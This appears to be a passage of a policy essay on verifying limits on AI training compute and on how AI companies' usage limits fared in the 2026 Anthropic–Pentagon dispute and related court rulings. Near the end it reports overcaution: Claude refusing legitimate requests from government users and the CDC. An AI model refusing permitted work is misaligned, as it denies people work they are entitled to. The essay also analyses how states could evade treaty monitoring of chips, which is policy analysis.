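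An accurate record of one run may still leave out a second, forbidden run. Power meters and other sensors could catch this by measuring the chips' total work and comparing it with the declared amount. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, the error in a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough for 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much safer, since a run of that size would have to stay hidden for more than a year and a half.

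Checks built into the chips could reveal the most. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a log of the chip's work. Confidential computing could then let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The partners in that pilot wanted it to succeed, whereas a government might want to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break today's versions. China and the United States would also have reason to distrust monitoring features designed by each other's companies. Older chips without secure features might need to be replaced.

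Limits on the links between chips would slow forbidden training, so inspectors would have less to detect. Five of the eight proposals include such limits. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, as they must to run a large model, but data would move slowly between groups. An operator would have to bypass the limits before training across the whole hall, which would add to the preparation time and might leave traces that a visiting inspector could see. The limits would become less useful as researchers find ways to train models over slow connections.

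People are another source of evidence. A large training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation. If each of 500 staff independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99%. With 20 staff it would be only 18%. The true figures would be lower, because a government would choose its staff for loyalty and threaten anyone who talked. They would fall further if AI could do more of the engineers' work. But whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues treat them as the checks that states could start using soonest. Many of the technical devices either do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat.

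Even good verification devices might not be enough if governments suspected that someone had learned to fool the devices. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort: states turn their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The states would lose all income from those chips. The chips would also still exist, so a government that expelled the inspectors could probably restart many of the chips within days.

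### Military use, copied weights and cyber operations

All these methods are meant to detect large training runs. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Much military AI needs less computing power. The base estimate is that the Pentagon's Maven system used about 460 chips on its busiest day of the Iran war. A rival that counted every chip in the United States could not have identified which 460 Maven was using. Even network monitoring would have shown a language model reading documents, which is also a common office use.

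A count of chips also misses copied weights. Training a leading model may have taken 10²⁶ operations or more, but a spy who steals the weights, or an engineer who downloads an open-weight model, doesn't have to repeat that training. In the breakout formula, C falls to zero, leaving only the time needed to copy and adapt the model. A treaty that limited training would therefore depend on companies guarding their weights well, though most proposals deal mainly with chips.

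Cyber operations need even less computing. One attempt at the simulated network takeover described earlier could use up to 100 million tokens. Under the assumptions used for Maven, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single chip could finish in a little over two days. The work would look like ordinary programming or a defender's search for security flaws.

Secret research is similarly hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state could develop better training methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them in a larger run on monitored chips. Inspectors who reviewed the larger run might notice an unfamiliar method, but they would not have that chance if the larger run were also hidden.

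### The case that large clusters are few and visible

Optimists can accept much of this and reply that a treaty need not catch everything. The most capable models come from huge clusters, which are expensive, need many staff and are visible from space. By one 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts. The number has grown since, but inspectors could plausibly visit them all. Advocates such as amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argue that good verification tools would let both countries slow down without trusting each other.

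Several checks together can also be much stronger than any one of them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: features on the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 2%. In practice they would not be fully independent. For example, a well-hidden site has no taps or sensors, so its owner has to evade only whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

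*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article that builds on this work calls verification "possible" but "not trivial".

The optimists' case depends heavily on where the limit is, because a lenient limit is much easier to verify than a strict one. A state that hid 10,000 chips would need about eight years to break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but about three days to break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A strict limit would leave a bigger safety margin, but it would require governments to find clusters that fit in an ordinary building. The optimists seem right to me about the largest training runs, at least for the next few years and if governments pay to build and test the devices. Their argument does not apply to limits on military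 use, which fall within what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

### Whether a compute reserve would look like preparation to cheat

A reserve like the one proposed for the Pentagon would change two terms in the breakout formula. It would guarantee a number of chips, and it would shorten preparation time because contracts, cleared staff and secure links would already be in place. A rival might see the reserve much as American planners see Chinese ferries with ramps strong enough for tanks. In 1922, a similar worry led the naval powers to ban gun mountings on merchant ships in peacetime.

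The chips themselves would probably not be the main concern. Applying the airline fleet's share to a 200,000-chip cluster gives a reserve of 14,000 chips, which would need three weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations and almost seven months to perform 10²⁶. Even without a reserve, the government could use its legal powers to take many more chips, and China's government has broader powers still. Each side presumably already assumes that the other would use these powers in a war.

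Secrecy would do more harm to trust. Foreign inspectors cannot easily enter a hall that is ready for classified work, and once military data arrive they may not be able to enter at all. If the United States exempted its reserve sites from monitoring, China would ask for the same exemption, and each could then do forbidden training where the other could not inspect. Exercises could also cause alarm, because if a company suddenly moved its customers off thousands of chips and connected the chips to a military network, a monitor might reasonably report the start of a breakout.

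Governments could reduce these fears by declaring the size and location of each reserve and announcing exercises in advance. The United States and China could use their incident channel for such notices if they widened its purpose. Declarations would also give an enemy a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues note that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

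A government could also design its reserve to make limits easier to verify. Most wartime demand would probably be for running existing models, so the government could build the reserve from small groups of chips with slow connections between them and let foreign inspectors check the wiring before any secret data arrived. The reserve could then support a system like Maven in a war, but training a large new model on it would first require visible work.

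## What happens to AI companies' commitments in a crisis

In 2026, many of the limits on American military AI were companies' promises rather than treaties that bound the government. The dispute that led to Claude's removal from the Pentagon's networks was about two of these promises.

### Who can change a promise, and who can enforce it

AI companies make commitments in several forms. They set usage policies for customers in general and agree contract terms with individual ones. They also publish safety frameworks, which are plans for testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. Some companies have also promised to pause development, or to limit how capable their models become, under certain conditions.

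| Promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company alone, unless a contract fixes the wording | The company, if it can see what users do |
| Contract term | Both parties together | Either party, by going to court or ending the contract |
| Safety framework | The company | Mostly the company, though California can fine large developers that break their published frameworks |
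| Promise to pause or limit capability | Whoever made it | Usually nobody, apart from pressure by staff, investors and the public |

Companies have dropped bans on military use without any crisis and without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025.

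### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was a two-year prototype agreement. Separately from that contract, Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven system, as Lawfare explains.

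Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were in a usage policy that Palantir and other partners had to accept. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and although a monitor in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

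In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the company's own policy.

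Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that agencies may legally buy and analyse data about Americans in bulk, with some phone location data as the main exception.

Suppose an agency bought the shopping, travel and browsing records of 100 million people. Human analysts could read only a tiny share of them. If a model needed 5,000 tokens to profile each person, profiling all of them would take 500 billion tokens, or 25 times what Maven processed on its busiest day of the Iran war. On the earlier base estimate, about 460 chips could do this in 25 days. A ban on mass surveillance would prevent it, but a ban limited to unlawful surveillance might not.

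Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Whether the Act allows that is unsettled. Lin later observed that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

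Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin noted in an earlier order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that, under this ban, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

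The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

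### The argument over a private veto

The Pentagon argues that if a use of AI is legal, elected officials and the people they appoint should decide whether it is wise, because they are responsible to the public for a war. Voters elect the President and Congress can question the Defense Secretary, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's managers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

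The limits also raise a practical worry, because words such as "autonomous" are imprecise. Suppose a model chooses which of 50 approaching attack boats a ship fires at, and an officer has ten seconds to cancel each shot. Anthropic's lawyers and the Navy's could reasonably disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare, and the captain would have no time to ask them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

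Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

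Contract wording alone can't remove that doubt, because the Pentagon depends on the developer for each new version. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A developer could train the next version to refuse a certain task, and testers might miss the change until a soldier needed that task done. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it creates uncertainty if its product is critical to military missions and it keeps control over lawful uses.

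Anthropic replied that it had no veto. Once Claude was running on a military network, the company could not alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he told the Pentagon that this included the one Michael had cited. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

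Anthropic also argued that it knew best how its own models fail. Similarly, an engine maker can set a maximum operating temperature without claiming authority over the air force. The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons fairly well, since Anthropic's objection was about reliability. It fits the limit on surveillance less well, because that objection is partly moral, and a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective.

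The Pentagon had good reason to buy from another company or to keep other suppliers ready, but its argument does much less to justify punishing Anthropic. The fear of a tampered update applies to every developer, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The company sued in California on 9 March. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear a challenge under the newer law. On 8 April, that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

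| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| First order | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

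Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Almost the only evidence for the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also ruled that the law targets covert sabotage, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later argued only that the company might supply a tampered update.

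In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a broader law. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but ruled that motive did not matter. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

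Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's replacement with a choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking the same label. That warning seems well founded, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that the refusals endangered national security, but this ruling gives it considerable latitude to do so.

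The rulings can stand together because the laws define the risk differently. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that they will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

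Nobody forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, so in that sense it kept its promise, but doing so was expensive. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. A smaller company might well have dropped the limits.

### The spy agency's exception

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies, the NSA, was using Anthropic's newest model. The NSA had access to Mythos by April despite the blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In May The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a report that the NSA's new contract with Anthropic would omit the phrase "any lawful use" and bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. White House officials wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

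The NSA could accept such a limit more easily than the rest of the Pentagon, because the law already forbids it to gather intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad. But the contract could be stricter than the law, because the NSA lawfully holds some Americans' messages that it picked up while spying on foreigners. If the contract bars the NSA from running Mythos on those messages, someone has to filter them out first.

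No public source has confirmed that the two sides signed the contract. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The negotiations suggest that at least some national security agencies can work under a supplier's limits. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, where a limit could cause a commander to lose a battle.

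### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI's contract for classified networks allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but also included terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The original wording barred "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information. Critics objected that this wording left public information open to mass analysis, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). An amendment in March ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government had bought.

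OpenAI's published terms prohibit its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it could loosen the limit without asking OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". He also told staff that they did not get to weigh in on whether a particular strike was good or bad, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

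According to DW, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies on 1 May, including OpenAI and Google. Oracle's addition brought the total to eight. All agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for any lawful purpose. Oracle had little to give up because it mainly rents out computing, but Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons just the previous year. A company that wanted narrower terms had to negotiate them in its own contract, as OpenAI had done.

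### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms of service on a foreign military. On 6 August The Guardian and its partners revealed that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier company review had found no evidence that Israel's military was breaking the rules, but after the report Microsoft hired lawyers to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

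Microsoft could act because the unit's data were on Microsoft's servers. The company said it had not looked at the customer's content, so it depended on journalists for evidence. It announced its action seven weeks after The Guardian's story, and the newspaper reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of publication. Microsoft's action therefore probably disrupted the surveillance without ending it. Other Israeli military work on Microsoft's cloud continued.

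Microsoft's customer was also foreign. An American company that cut off an American military unit during a war could expect the treatment Anthropic got, or a compulsory order. The episode also partly supports the Pentagon's fear of relying on a supplier that can turn off a service.

### Safety frameworks in an emergency

Several leading developers included exceptions in their safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than that rival. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that in such a case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework's measures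 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A war would make these exceptions easier to invoke and harder to check. The rival might be a secret Chinese project, and a company would have to rely on its own government's account of it, even though that government might be the customer asking it to remove the safeguards.

Promises to pause are weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic had gone further in 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped its commitment to stop training alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead.

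These exceptions deal with competitors, not government orders. A framework is a company's own document, so it gives no legal defence against a valid federal order. The company would have to amend the framework or break it. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but a valid federal order would probably override the state law.

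Suppose the Pentagon wants a released model fine-tuned within two weeks to plan cyber attacks. The developer would already have tested the original model. OpenAI's framework calls for new tests when a change makes the old results unreliable, and OpenAI decides when that has happened. If military engineers do the fine-tuning on a closed network, the developer may never see the fine-tuned model.

Company tests under these frameworks also look mainly for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would not show whether a model picks the right building to bomb. The Pentagon is responsible for testing that, but its Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the tests. A rushed military version would therefore probably get some testing, but less than a public release, and the results might be secret. Commercial pressure alone has already shortened testing. The Financial Times reported in April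 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with several months for earlier models.

### Proposed limits on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit on 30 November 2026. Under their plan, AI labs would agree how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

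perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it as a measure would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text.

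Kaplan's objection is especially serious for military use. Engineers could train a model to break into networks while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse, so the model would remain within the limit. An agreement between labs also cannot bind a government that takes a copy of the weights and trains it further. But a shared limit would remove one common excuse for dropping safeguards, that rivals have already dropped theirs.

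### Making promises last

Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. A new law would narrow the uses permitted under every contract with an "any lawful use" clause at once. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it.

Legislation is slow, and governments can interpret it in unexpected ways. Astral Codex Ten describes how intelligence officials used "collecting" to mean searching a database rather than building it, which let one official deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. A law would also probably include emergency exceptions. Still, legislation is the only one of these remedies that would cover every supplier and the government's own models.

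Publishing contracts would help outsiders find such loopholes. OpenAI amended its terms after critics attacked the part it had published, but most contracts get no such scrutiny. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Officials can fairly object that publishing a full contract might reveal to an enemy what a system can do, but they could publish the limits on use and keep the technical details secret. Published limits would not show whether the Pentagon complied with them, so an inspector general with access to usage records would have to check.

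Technical limits such as trained refusals work even on a closed network, at least until someone retrains the model. But a model often can't determine whether a phone record belongs to an American or whether an officer has approved a strike, so it will refuse some legitimate requests and allow some forbidden ones. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. After the Washington ruling, trained refusals also carry a legal risk, because the judges treated Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour as part of the danger. Limits that the Pentagon has tested and agreed to in writing would be safer for both sides.

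Having several suppliers would give the Pentagon less reason to threaten any one of them, but it would also make each company's promise less effective. If each of four suppliers independently had a 70% chance of refusing a request, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If each had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept would still be 34%.

Companies could avoid losing business to less careful rivals by all adopting the same limits, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer may break competition law. The government could set common terms instead, as the White House hoped to do with the NSA contract, but a later administration could then remove a limit from every new contract.
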